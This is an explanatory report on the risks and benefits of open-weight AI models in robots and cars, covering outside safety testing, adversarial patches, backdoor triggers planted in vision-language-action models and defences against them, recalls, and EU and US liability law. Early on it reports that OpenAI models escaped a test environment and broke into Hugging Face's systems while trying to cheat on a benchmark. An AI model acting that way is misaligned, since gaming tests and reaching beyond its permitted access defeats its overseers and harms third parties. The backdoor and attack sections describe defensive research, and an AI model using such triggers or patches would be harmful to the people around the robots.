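Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that people had exaggerated the danger. If Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought hacking would have increased, but as a faster continuation of an existing trend. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable as Mythos. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

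A run of serious software flaws followed, including some in the programming language PHP and the coding platform GitLab, and some people called it "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely kept to it but said that he was nervous about it and was no expert on hacking. He also thought that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive changes the software industry would have to make.

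Keeping a model's weights secret does not always prevent this kind of attack. Axios reports that in July, OpenAI's closed models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark.

Lambert also points out that many other things have to go right for an attack to succeed. The research organisation Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it. Similarly, an attacker has to be near the window cleaner while it is on the glass.

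None of these tests or reports traces a physical injury or a burglary to an open-weight model. Lambert said the disruption had so far affected only companies that run large digital products, but that this could change.

Such a case would be hard to recognise, because a burglar who ran a downloaded model at home would leave no records with its developer, and the family might never learn that anyone had been watching through the vacuum. Using a hosted model does leave records with the provider, and Anthropic's reports on misuse come from such records. Counts of known misuse will therefore tend to make closed models look worse, relative to open ones, than they are.

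## What do defenders gain from open weights?

Open weights let people other than a model's maker test, retrain and repair it, including university researchers, rival companies and the integrators that build on it. The maker of a closed product can do this work without publishing anything, because it has the weights. Outsiders have found dangerous faults in open driving systems, though often in the code around the model rather than the weights.

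### Outside tests of openpilot

Because comma.ai publishes the code and trained weights of its driver-assistance system, openpilot, researchers can connect it to a driving simulator and look for crashes. In *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this with version 0.8.5. That version estimated the distance to the vehicle ahead with both a camera and a radar, then applied a set of rules to choose between the two estimates. The researchers searched for crashes in which one sensor was right but openpilot used the other sensor's estimate.

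In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in from the right. The radar put the cyclist 3.9 metres ahead, close to the true distance of 2.9 metres, but the camera model had low confidence that anything was there. Except at very low speeds, the car's software used the radar reading only if the camera model's confidence was above 50%. The car kept accelerating and hit the cyclist.

The researchers replayed each crash, changing only the rules so that the car always used the more accurate sensor. If the crash no longer happened, they concluded that the rules had caused it. They found more than 150 such crashes across openpilot's own rules and a popular alternative. They deliberately looked for bad scenes, so the total doesn't indicate how often openpilot crashes on real roads. Someone testing a closed car might have found the crash with the cyclist, but couldn't have traced it to the 50% rule.

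openpilot's users report faults in public as well. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study of 235 openpilot bugs, which researchers collected from 1,293 proposed code changes and 694 reports. About 31% involved the connection to a particular model of car, and 26% involved planning or controlling the car's movements. An owner can search these records for their own car, whereas carmakers usually keep such lists private.

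Outside researchers sometimes test old versions of a product. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) examines memory faults in the driving model of openpilot 0.8.9, a version only slightly newer than the one Zhong and colleagues had tested nearly five years earlier.

Researchers have had similar success with other open systems. *SafePlanner* (2026) ran 20,635 simulated tests of the planning software in Apollo, Baidu's open driving system. It found 520 hazardous behaviours, traced them to 15 kinds of cause, and confirmed several of the causes by fixing them. In *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), AI agents examined PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots for drones. The agents flagged 428 possible flaws, which people then checked and stripped of duplicates, leaving 105 new flaws.

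These drone flaws and openpilot's rules about the radar were in ordinary code, so defenders could not have found them from weights alone. The main AI agents in the drone study also ran on GPT-5.4, a closed model, so the defenders in that study needed open code more than an open model.

### Checking claims about attacks

Open weights also let researchers check whether a published attack is as dangerous as its inventors say. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, re-ran seven patch attacks on OpenVLA in simulation. They made each patch using one group of tasks, then tested it on that group and three others. The attacks were as dangerous as claimed. OpenVLA normally completed between 53% and 78% of its tasks, depending on the group, but never more than 10% with a patch in view.

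Three of the attacks could also work on π0. Two of them did little damage outside the group of tasks used to make the patch, where π0 still completed 65% to 97% of tasks, compared with 85% to 95% normally. The third cut π0's success rate to between 8% and 40%. An integrator could use these results to choose between the two models or decide which attack to prepare for, and could repeat the test on its own fine-tuned version.

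### Training a robot on attacks

A defender can train a model on many examples of an attack so that it learns to act correctly anyway. Researchers call this adversarial training. It changes the weights, so the defender needs either a copy of them or a provider that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model.

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tried this against attacks on a robot's sensors. The attacks included shining a laser into the camera, projecting false images, and blurring the picture by disrupting the image stabiliser with ultrasound. None of these requires the model's weights, so keeping the weights secret would not have prevented them.

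The researchers fine-tuned four open models on data in which 30% of the examples contained one of six camera attacks. OpenVLA had been the most vulnerable and improved the most. The table shows the share of simulated tasks OpenVLA completed under medium-strength attacks, averaged over four groups of tasks.

| Condition | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.5% | 73.7% |
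| Laser blinding | 52.5% | 70.4% |
| Projected images | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference | 42.6% | 61.6% |
| Cut-up images from electromagnetic interference | 4.2% | 15.6% |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 24.4% | 68.2% |
| Blur from ultrasound | Under 0.1% | 44.4% |

The training lowered OpenVLA's normal performance by about three percentage points. That is worthwhile if attacks are likely, but for a robot that nobody attacks, it means about three more failures in every 100 tasks. π0's performance fell by only about two points on average, but its success rate on long tasks fell from 85.2% to 77.4%.

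These results have two major limitations. The researchers tested the trained models only on the six kinds of attack used in training, so the results don't show how well the models would withstand a new kind. They also tested the defence only in simulation, which seems to have underestimated how much attacks affect π0. Before any adversarial training, π0 completed about 61% of simulated tasks under the strongest ultrasound attack. On a real arm with a different task, it succeeded in only 1 of 10 trials under ultrasound, compared with all 10 without an attack.

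### Catching an attack as it happens

Defenders who have the weights can also examine what a robot's model computes from each camera image, and so look for signs of an attack while the robot is working. Some simpler methods, which don't need the weights, compress or blur every image to disrupt an adversarial patch, but they failed to stop the attack in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026).

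Wang, Li and Xu noticed that many patches interfere with how a model represents the robot's own arm. Some create features that resemble a second arm, and others suppress the features of the real one. A patch cannot change the sensors in the robot's joints, so the researchers use those sensors, the arm's dimensions and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. They then compare that position with where the model's internal features place the arm.

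To do this, they divide the image into small squares and calculate

D = √(p₁d₁² + p₂d₂² + … + pₙdₙ²)

Here p is the share of the arm-like features found in a square, and d is that square's distance from the nearest place where the arm should be. If all of these features are on the real arm, D is zero. If 10% of them are on a patch eight squares away and the rest are on the real arm, D is √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5. When D exceeds a set limit, the software makes the model ignore the parts of the image that raised D.

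The researchers tested this on a real WidowX arm that had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defence switched on, the software detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the arm succeeded in 16 of them.

They also designed new patches to evade the defence, assuming the attacker knew exactly how it worked. The patches that avoided detection did little more harm than random noise. That is encouraging, but they tested the defence only in simulation, against variants of a single attack on OpenVLA. π0's design had also seemed resistant until Tae and Lee designed an attack to exploit its internals. Wang, Li and Xu accept that their check could miss a patch that changes how the model sees an object without changing how it sees the arm. The printed patch that made a robot pick up a watch instead of a toy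 bee might be of this kind.

Another defence may be too slow for a car. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for places in the image that attract an unusual amount of the model's attention, alters them, and checks whether the model's attention returns to the task. In simulation, this raised OpenVLA's success rate under one attack from zero to about 53%. Each decision took 549 milliseconds on average, and a car at 30 miles an hour would travel more than 7 metres in that time.

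### Running a robot without its vendor

A robot that relies on a hosted model stops working if the connection or the maker's servers fail. Even a service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. An integrator can avoid these outages by downloading the weights and running the model on site, since a gaming graphics card is enough for many robot models.

A downloaded copy of a model remains usable if the vendor withdraws the model or goes out of business. This is a clearer advantage than working offline, which a closed product can also do if it carries its model inside. Michaelov and colleagues point out that the two 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 that researchers had compared are no longer available. An integrator that had built a robot around one of them would have had to switch to another model and repeat its safety tests. But having the weights would not keep a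 robot working if it also needed the vendor's servers for its maps or log-in.

Tse and colleagues see a similar benefit for security teams, which can use an open model to investigate an attack without depending on a few closed providers. This could help a small robot company during an attack on its fleet if it had set up the model beforehand.

### Can many readers find a flaw in a model?

Supporters of open-source software argue that bugs are found quickly when many people can read the code. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* similarly argues that flaws in closed AI systems may go unnoticed for longer because fewer people work on them.

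Even when code is public, flaws can go unfixed. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that flaws in driving software tended to persist from one version to the next. The R Street Institute describes a flaw in Ray, a popular open-source tool for running AI software, that exposed thousands of companies to attackers in March 2024.

Still, people can read code, and programs can help them. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used automatic scanners to look for security weaknesses in three open driving systems, openpilot, Apollo and Autoware. A person has to judge whether each warning matters, but the scanner at least identifies the line of code to check.

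People can't understand a model's weights by reading them as they would lines of code. At one weight a second, a person would need about 222 years to read the 7 billion in a model the size of OpenVLA, and would learn almost nothing about how it controls a robot. In the simulated crash with the cyclist, anyone who knows the programming language can read the 50% rule and change it, but nobody can trace the camera model's uncertainty about the cyclist to a single weight, because its confidence depended on a calculation involving a great many of them.

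The open-source argument applies only partly to weights. Many people can test a downloaded model and share what they find, but their tests show only how it behaves in the situations they thought to try.

### A blue mug

This is a serious weakness when someone has hidden a fault on purpose. An attacker can train a model to fail only when it sees a particular object, such as the red mug in the bit-flip attack, and then publish it for download. Integrators used to have some protection, because fine-tuning a model on their own data tended to erase the trigger. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed that a trigger can survive if the attacker puts it in the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes least.

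Researchers planted triggers such as a blue mug in three open vision-language-action models (VLAs), then fine-tuned the models on clean data as an integrator would. In simulation, the altered OpenVLA completed about 95% of its tasks without the trigger in view and about 3% with it.

On a real Franka arm, the altered model succeeded in 28.3% of trials without the trigger and 5.3% with it. A normal model succeeded in only 29.3%, so the arm usually failed these tasks even without the attack. The researchers give the attack's success rate as 79.8% because they measure the drop in task success relative to the normal model, and here too a successful attack means only that the robot failed its task.

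Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a trigger. Suppose the trigger object appears in one household scene in 100,000, and an integrator tests its robot in 10,000 scenes. The chance that the object appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

The integrator would therefore miss it about nine times out of ten, and even if the robot failed once, a tester might dismiss the failure as bad luck.

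Finding the alteration in the weights is hard too. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) planted triggers in models that interpret images by changing as little as 0.0003% of the weights, which would be 21,000 in a model with 7 billion. If the integrator has a clean copy from a trusted source, comparing the two files will reveal the changes. That won't help if the original developer planted the trigger.

Researchers have made some progress in finding backdoor triggers by inspecting a model's weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) examined two small language models without running them and identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases. But Khilar also found ways for an attacker to defeat the method. The method ranks the words in a model's vocabulary, so it would be hard to apply to a robot, where there is no comparable list of the objects, such as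 mugs, stickers and toys, that might serve as triggers.

The most practical defence so far, described in *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), responds when a trigger appears. It monitors the model's internal calculations for a pattern that triggers tend to produce, finds the part of the image responsible and paints over it. Fu, Guo and colleagues tested it on a real robot running an altered version of π0.5, with a purple block as the trigger.

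| Task | Altered model, no trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting strawberries in a bowl | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Moving a plate and stacking blocks | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The defence restored most of the lost performance, and it raised no false alarms in simulated runs without a trigger. It requires access to the model's internal calculations, which hosted services don't normally provide. Fu and colleagues do not claim that the defence would stop an attacker who knew about it and designed a trigger to avoid it.

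Fu and colleagues also re-ran Zhou and colleagues' attack in simulation. Zhou and colleagues had found that resetting 20% of the model's modules left the attack 90.4% effective. In the re-run, the same defence cut the attack's effectiveness to about 60% on average, but the result ranged from 21% on one group of tasks to 99% on another. The two teams calculate effectiveness slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. An integrator shouldn't rely on this defence, but it may work better than Zhou and colleagues' result suggested.

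A dishonest employee could also plant a trigger in a closed model, and outsiders would have even less chance of finding it. But open distribution also lets a stranger offer an altered model to every integrator at once.

### Who benefits first?

How large an advantage attackers have over defenders depends on how many flaws there are. The advantage seems overwhelming because an attacker needs only one input that works, while a defender has to find the flaw, correct it and get the correction to every machine.

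Defenders can make people safer without finding every flaw. Suppose a robot has 20 flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any particular one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Repairing 15 of the flaws lowers that chance to 41%, and repairing 19 lowers it to 10%.

This works best for flaws in code, which are limited in number and usually stay fixed. It works badly for adversarial patches, because an attacker who finds one picture blocked can compute another. Defenders need a method against patches that covers a whole class of attacks, such as comparing the model's view of the arm with readings from the joint sensors.

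Defenders gain more when a company publishes a model's weights long before it releases the product that uses them. If the model is already in thousands of robots, attackers can start attacking those robots the same day, and with the weights they may need only minutes to compute an adversarial patch. NVIDIA released its Alpamayo driving models months before the first cars with models derived from them were due, so outsiders had time to look for faults before any passenger was at risk. However, the carmakers' own versions may have faults that the published models don't.

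A researcher who finds a flaw in a shared base model can warn every integrator that uses it, but attackers also learn about the flaw in all those products. Tse and colleagues point out that a company hosting a model can correct it for everyone, while a corrected open model protects people only if integrators adopt it. Open weights therefore help defenders most when someone is responsible for each product and updates it quickly, and help attackers when an integrator no longer maintains robots that are still in use.

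### Vetted access to a closed model

A maker could instead keep its weights private and let selected researchers study them under an agreement. The researchers could run most of the tests described here on the maker's computers, so no copy would leave the building and attackers would not get the weights.

Giving vetted researchers access to the product itself, including its fine-tuned weights, emergency-stop software and memory for road signs, could be more useful to passengers and pedestrians than an open base model. The team that tested stickers on four cars could only infer why most of the stickers failed, but with access to the software they might have found out in an afternoon.

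The value of such an arrangement depends on its terms. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that providers of closed language models could let researchers choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give credible assurances that they are doing so. They knew of no provider that did all this. For a car or a robot, researchers would also need to know that the version they tested is the one in use, and to retest after each major update.

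The maker also shouldn't be able to choose only friendly researchers or stop them from publishing unfavorable results. An open release avoids this problem because anyone can test a downloaded model, or repeat somebody else's test, without permission. A regulator could choose the researchers instead, but it would have to decide in advance whom to admit. It would probably have turned down Sammy Azdoufal, who found the DJI flaw while trying to steer his own vacuum.

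## Who can repair a faulty product, and who pays for harm?

Suppose the delivery robots described earlier often fail to detect wheelchairs in low light, because the open base model inside them was trained on too few examples of them. One evening a robot hits a woman in a wheelchair and breaks her wrist. Somebody now has to fix the other robots, and somebody may have to pay for her injury.

### Correcting the other robots

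If one company had made both the model and the robot, it could retrain the model, test the new version, and install it on its servers or send it to every robot over the air.

The delivery robots are harder to correct because the developer and the integrator are separate companies. The developer can publish corrected weights but can't install them. The integrator has to learn that a new version exists, fine-tune it on its own recordings, compress it, test it and send it to the robots. The integrator may hesitate, since a new base model could handle wheelchairs better and something else worse.

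However, the integrator has the weights, so it can add examples of wheelchairs to its own training data and correct its copy without waiting for the developer.

Suppose ten companies have each sold 1,000 robots built on the same model. Eight adopt the correction, one decides it isn't worth the cost, and one has gone out of business. That leaves 2,000 robots with the fault, and people on the pavement can't tell which ones they are.

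### How a base model passes on its flaws

Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few open base models, the products' failures become correlated. Suppose any base model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If ten products use ten separately developed models, on average one product will have such a flaw, and all ten almost never will. If the ten products share one model, the average is still one, but there is a 10% chance that all ten have the flaw.

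A pedestrian who meets one robot faces the same average risk whether or not companies share a model. With a shared model, though, every company's robots in a city might fail to detect wheelchairs on the same evening, and a supermarket that changed supplier would get the same fault again. A closed maker with a very large fleet concentrates risk in a similar way.

An integrator can also introduce a fault while adapting a sound model. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. A very simple robot shows how this could happen. It sets its speed v from the distance d to the nearest thing ahead:

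v = w × d

The developer sets the weight w at 0.5, so the robot moves at 1 metre per second when a person is 2 metres away. The integrator then fine-tunes the robot on recordings of a skilled operator who drives at 1.5 metres per second when 2 metres from a hedge. This raises w to 0.75. The robot now moves at 1.5 metres per second when a person is 2 metres away, although no recording shows anyone driving fast near a person.

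A real model can distinguish people from hedges, but many of the same weights influence how it responds to both. The integrator could reduce the problem by mixing the developer's safety examples into its own data, if the developer has published them. Either way, it should repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning. The evidence Tse and colleagues cite concerns general-purpose models, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a robot.

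### Waymo's robotaxis and the roadworks

Waymo's 2026 recall of its driving software shows how quickly the maker of a closed product can act. Most of the dates below come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The date of Waymo's first report comes from NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall (2026).

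| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, robotaxis drive past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway roadworks |
| 18 May | Seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active roadworks |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 12 June | Waymo reports the recall to NHTSA |
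| 16 June | Waymo starts installing corrected software |
| 25 June | Robotaxis begin to return to freeways |
| 29 June | All the affected robotaxis that can drive themselves have the new software |

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and installing the software took 13 days. But just over eleven weeks passed between the first incident and the end of the recall, and Waymo spent most of that time recognising the problem and working out a correction. In April, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the robotaxis responded to closures, but those measures did not prevent the incidents in May.

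Waymo can restrict its robotaxis' operating area sooner than it can repair their software. On 20 April, an empty robotaxi detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and slowed, but drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day, using weather controls and map changes. It was still developing the final repair on 6 May.

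Waymo owns all these vehicles, so it didn't have to notify any owners. The form has no entry for notifying passengers or other road users.

Waymo could act quickly because it owns its fleet and controls the software. Neither requires secret weights, so an integrator that leased out robots built on a downloaded model could restrict and update them just as fast. A maker that sells machines with a closed model has less control, because some owners will never connect them to the internet or accept an update.

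### When the maker of a robot closes down

An over-the-air update also needs a company to send it. Moxie was a robot that the American company Embodied designed to help children practise social skills, such as taking turns and making eye contact. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reached tens of thousands of American families.

At the end of 2024 Embodied, which made the children's robot Moxie, announced that it was closing. Moxie needed cloud language models to talk and a cloud program called KidFilter to keep conversations suitable for children, according to HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug*. Embodied expected the service to stop within days. AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* adds that refunds, warranties and repairs would also end, but families on payment plans would still owe money.

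Embodied then released OpenMoxie, software that lets a computer in the family's home take over from the company's servers. In its notice to owners, *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied said that its servers would close by 30 January and that owners had to install a final update on the robot before then. Embodied offered no technical support or security patches and referred people with questions to a Reddit forum.

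Families needed a computer on the home network, the program Docker and a paid OpenAI account, according to the instructions in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a public copy of the project. They could keep Moxie's daily missions and reading activities and write their own conversations. They lost some newer activities and the parents' app, and the instructions list no replacement for KidFilter. The robot still depended on a closed cloud model, now OpenAI's. Running an open-weight language model at home could have removed that dependence, but it would have required a more powerful computer than the Raspberry Pi that OpenMoxie can run on.

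OpenMoxie therefore rescued Moxie for some technically confident owners who acted in time. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* says that many owners missed the final update, but gives no figure. Yang and colleagues call OpenMoxie's release damage control. *Rip Moxie* (Jonas, Tanaka and Su, 2026), which studied the company's messages and owners' reactions online, concluded that the shutdown left parents to do the technical work as well as comfort their children.

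It is less clear whether the law should make companies keep such robots running. Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a video of children upset by the shutdown, then asked whether services like this should have to continue. They were almost evenly divided, even though the video probably encouraged sympathy for the families. Several participants suggested designing robots whose basic functions work offline, which would help owners without obliging a bankrupt company to pay for servers.

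### Who pays under the new EU rules

The woman in the wheelchair didn't buy the robot or agree to any terms, but that doesn't weaken her claim in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, entitles anyone injured by a defective product to compensation, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. A contract can't remove this right, so an injured owner has it too, and may also have a claim against the seller under the contract.

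The directive covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. Robots sold earlier stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive's original wording was "after 9 December", which left products first sold on that day under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December".

Under the European Union's directive, software now counts as a product, whether it runs inside a robot or on a server. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the rules, include AI systems as products but exclude information such as "the mere source code of software". The directive's articles don't mention weights. A model running in a robot is clearly covered as part of the robot, but a court might have to decide whether a file of weights on a website is software or only information.

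The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a robot model for research would probably qualify if its licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. Charging nothing isn't enough, because a company can give software away as part of its business. NVIDIA might not qualify, because it benefits commercially when carmakers run models derived from Alpamayo on its chips.

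comma.ai would have a weaker case if it supplied openpilot in the EU. It sells the device that runs the software and collects driving data by default, and the recitals treat supply in exchange for personal data as commercial in most cases. Calling the software "not a product" wouldn't settle the matter, and under the recitals a warning can't make a defective product safe.

The exemption protects the developer of a free model but not a company that puts the model in a commercial robot. The delivery robot's integrator is the manufacturer because it sells the robot under its own name.

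| Cause of the defect | Is the integrator liable? | Is the model's developer liable? |
|---|---|---|
| A free model supplied outside commerce | Yes | No |
| A defective model supplied commercially | Yes | Yes |
| The integrator's own fine-tuning of a sound model | Yes | No |

When both companies are liable, the woman can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can divide the cost between themselves. If the developer is a small company, the integrator may have agreed in advance not to recover the money from it. That agreement wouldn't reduce what the woman receives.

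Other people's actions don't reduce her compensation either. Suppose a stranger's adversarial patch made the robot swerve into her. If the court decided that people were entitled to expect a pavement robot to withstand such a patch, the integrator would have to pay her in full, although the stranger was also to blame. Her own carelessness could reduce the amount. An injured owner is more likely than a bystander to be accused of carelessness, because an owner has more opportunities to misuse the robot.

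Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control or from the lack of a necessary safety update. A company that can still update its robots therefore remains responsible for their software. But the company isn't liable for a missing safety update if it supplied the update and the owner never installed it. An injured bystander might then have to claim under ordinary national law from the owner, who might have no insurance.

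The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover an invasion of privacy on its own, so the owner of a hacked vacuum would need to claim under another law, such as data protection law.

If the integrator has gone bankrupt and closed down, and the free model's developer is exempt, the woman may have nobody to claim from under the directive. The directive allows EU countries to set up compensation schemes for such cases but does not require them to.

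### Europe's duty to report and repair flaws

The Product Liability Directive does not require manufacturers to provide updates. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) addresses updates more directly. It covers most products that connect to a network, including household robots, but not cars approved under the EU's vehicle rules, which have separate security requirements. The EU's legal database marks the act as changed since its adoption, but its reporting duties began on schedule on 11 September 2026.

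According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), guidance from Ireland's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, a manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of learning about the flaw, and a final one within 14 days of making a correction or workaround available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. The duty covers flaws in components from other companies, so an integrator must report an exploited flaw in its base model once it confirms that its robot is affected.

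Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's other duties, including the duty to handle flaws throughout a product's life, start on 11 December 2027. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026), the reporting duties also apply to products already on the market. The European Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance in July.

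The 24-hour deadline for exploited flaws would probably not have sped up the repair of the Shark vacuums, even if it had been in force, because it starts only when there is reliable evidence of a malicious attack. There was no public evidence of one. The duties that start in 2027 are more relevant to a flaw that a researcher finds before an attacker does.

Organisations that support open-source projects without selling the software have lighter duties. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires them to have a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of flaws. Such a policy may lead to a fix for a shared component, but an integrator still has to install it in the robots.

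A manufacturer's failure to follow safety rules can also help an injured person in court. If the manufacturer violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

### A Florida verdict against Tesla

In the United States, product liability comes mainly from state law. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for it. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

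In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than" supported it.

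If the $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33% share, the total loss was about $129 million. Under the EU directive, an injured bystander could claim the whole amount from the manufacturer of a defective car, even if the driver was mostly to blame. But European courts might award much less for the same injuries, and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court. Four business groups supported it in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). According to the brief, Florida courts use two tests for a defect. One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and whether leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Both tests depend on what was known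 and technically possible when the company made the car.

The victims' side argued that the car lacked three features:

- a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the lane

The business groups reply that these features were not standard in 2019, and that this kind of automatic braking might make cars stop for hazards that don't exist. They also stress that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's driver assistance. They say no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and argue that punishing Tesla for leaving out further safety features will discourage companies from offering any.

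Their best point is about the accelerator, because it raises doubt about whether the missing features would have changed anything once McGee had dropped his phone. The argument about industry standards is weaker. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that monitored the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways, so both features were possible, even if few cars had them. They might also have helped before the emergency, by preventing McGee from using Autopilot on that road or from getting used to looking away.

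Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also asked the court to overturn the verdict. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million instead of $200 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August.

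### Proving a defect without the model or the logs

The victims' side could point to the three missing features without explaining how Tesla's model worked. The woman in the wheelchair has a harder case if the delivery robot had all the usual safety features but failed to recognise her.

An expert could investigate by feeding the robot's camera images from that evening back into its model, using the exact weights in the robot at the time. The companies that make and operate the robot hold both the images and the weights. The public base model is a poor substitute, because fine-tuning and compression changed its weights.

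An update may also have replaced the weights since the accident. By 29 June, the Waymo robotaxis in the recall no longer ran the software that had driven some of them into roadworks in May. Nobody can repeat the test unless the company keeps a copy of each old version and the recorded images.

Under the EU directive, once an injured person has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, in a form she can understand. The judge can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the robot was defective. According to the directive's recitals, the court must also presume this if the robot lacks a logging system that the law requires.

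Even with the weights, her expert may be unable to explain the failure. If proving the defect is excessively difficult for technical reasons, she only has to show that the robot was likely to be defective, without explaining how its AI works. Her evidence might include a doorbell video of the accident, reports of similar accidents, and tests in which an identical robot repeatedly fails to detect wheelchairs at dusk. The company can still try to prove that the robot was safe.

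A later update that improves how the robot detects wheelchairs would not by itself prove her case. Under the directive, a product isn't defective just because a better version exists. This rule is sensible, since companies might otherwise delay safety updates for fear of losing in court. A recall would count as evidence, but it wouldn't create a presumption that the robot was defective.

American courts can also order companies to hand over evidence and penalise those that refuse, but plaintiffs can still struggle to get it. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* describes a family who accuse Tesla of repeatedly withholding records of underbody impact tests and want the court to decide the case against the company as a penalty. Those tests concern the car's structure, not its driving software, but a family seeking Autopilot records could face the same obstacle.

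An expert can study the published code and weights of an open system such as openpilot without a court order. The expert would still need the car's logs and a copy of its installed software, which the owner might have changed. If so, the maker could argue that the change caused the crash.

Investigating a model can also cost more than the claim is worth. Suppose the woman could expect €10,000 for her broken wrist, but an expert would charge €30,000 to examine the robot's images and weights. Few lawyers would advise her to pay for that, even if she were likely to win. The directive's presumptions may help her most by letting her bring the case without a full investigation.

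## What are the arguments for and against open release, and what have governments done?

The debate about open release is over whether developers should publish their models' weights and whether governments should have a say in that decision. Most people in this debate have large language models in mind, so some of their arguments don't apply well to delivery robots.

### The case for open release

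If a few companies hold all the capable models, they decide who can use them, for what and at what price. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights lower the barriers for new companies and give more people a say in how developers build and test models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has also campaigned for open models. Both Nvidia and Z.ai, which wrote the framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI, have a commercial interest in open release. Nvidia sells processors that run these models, and Z.ai competes by publishing its weights.

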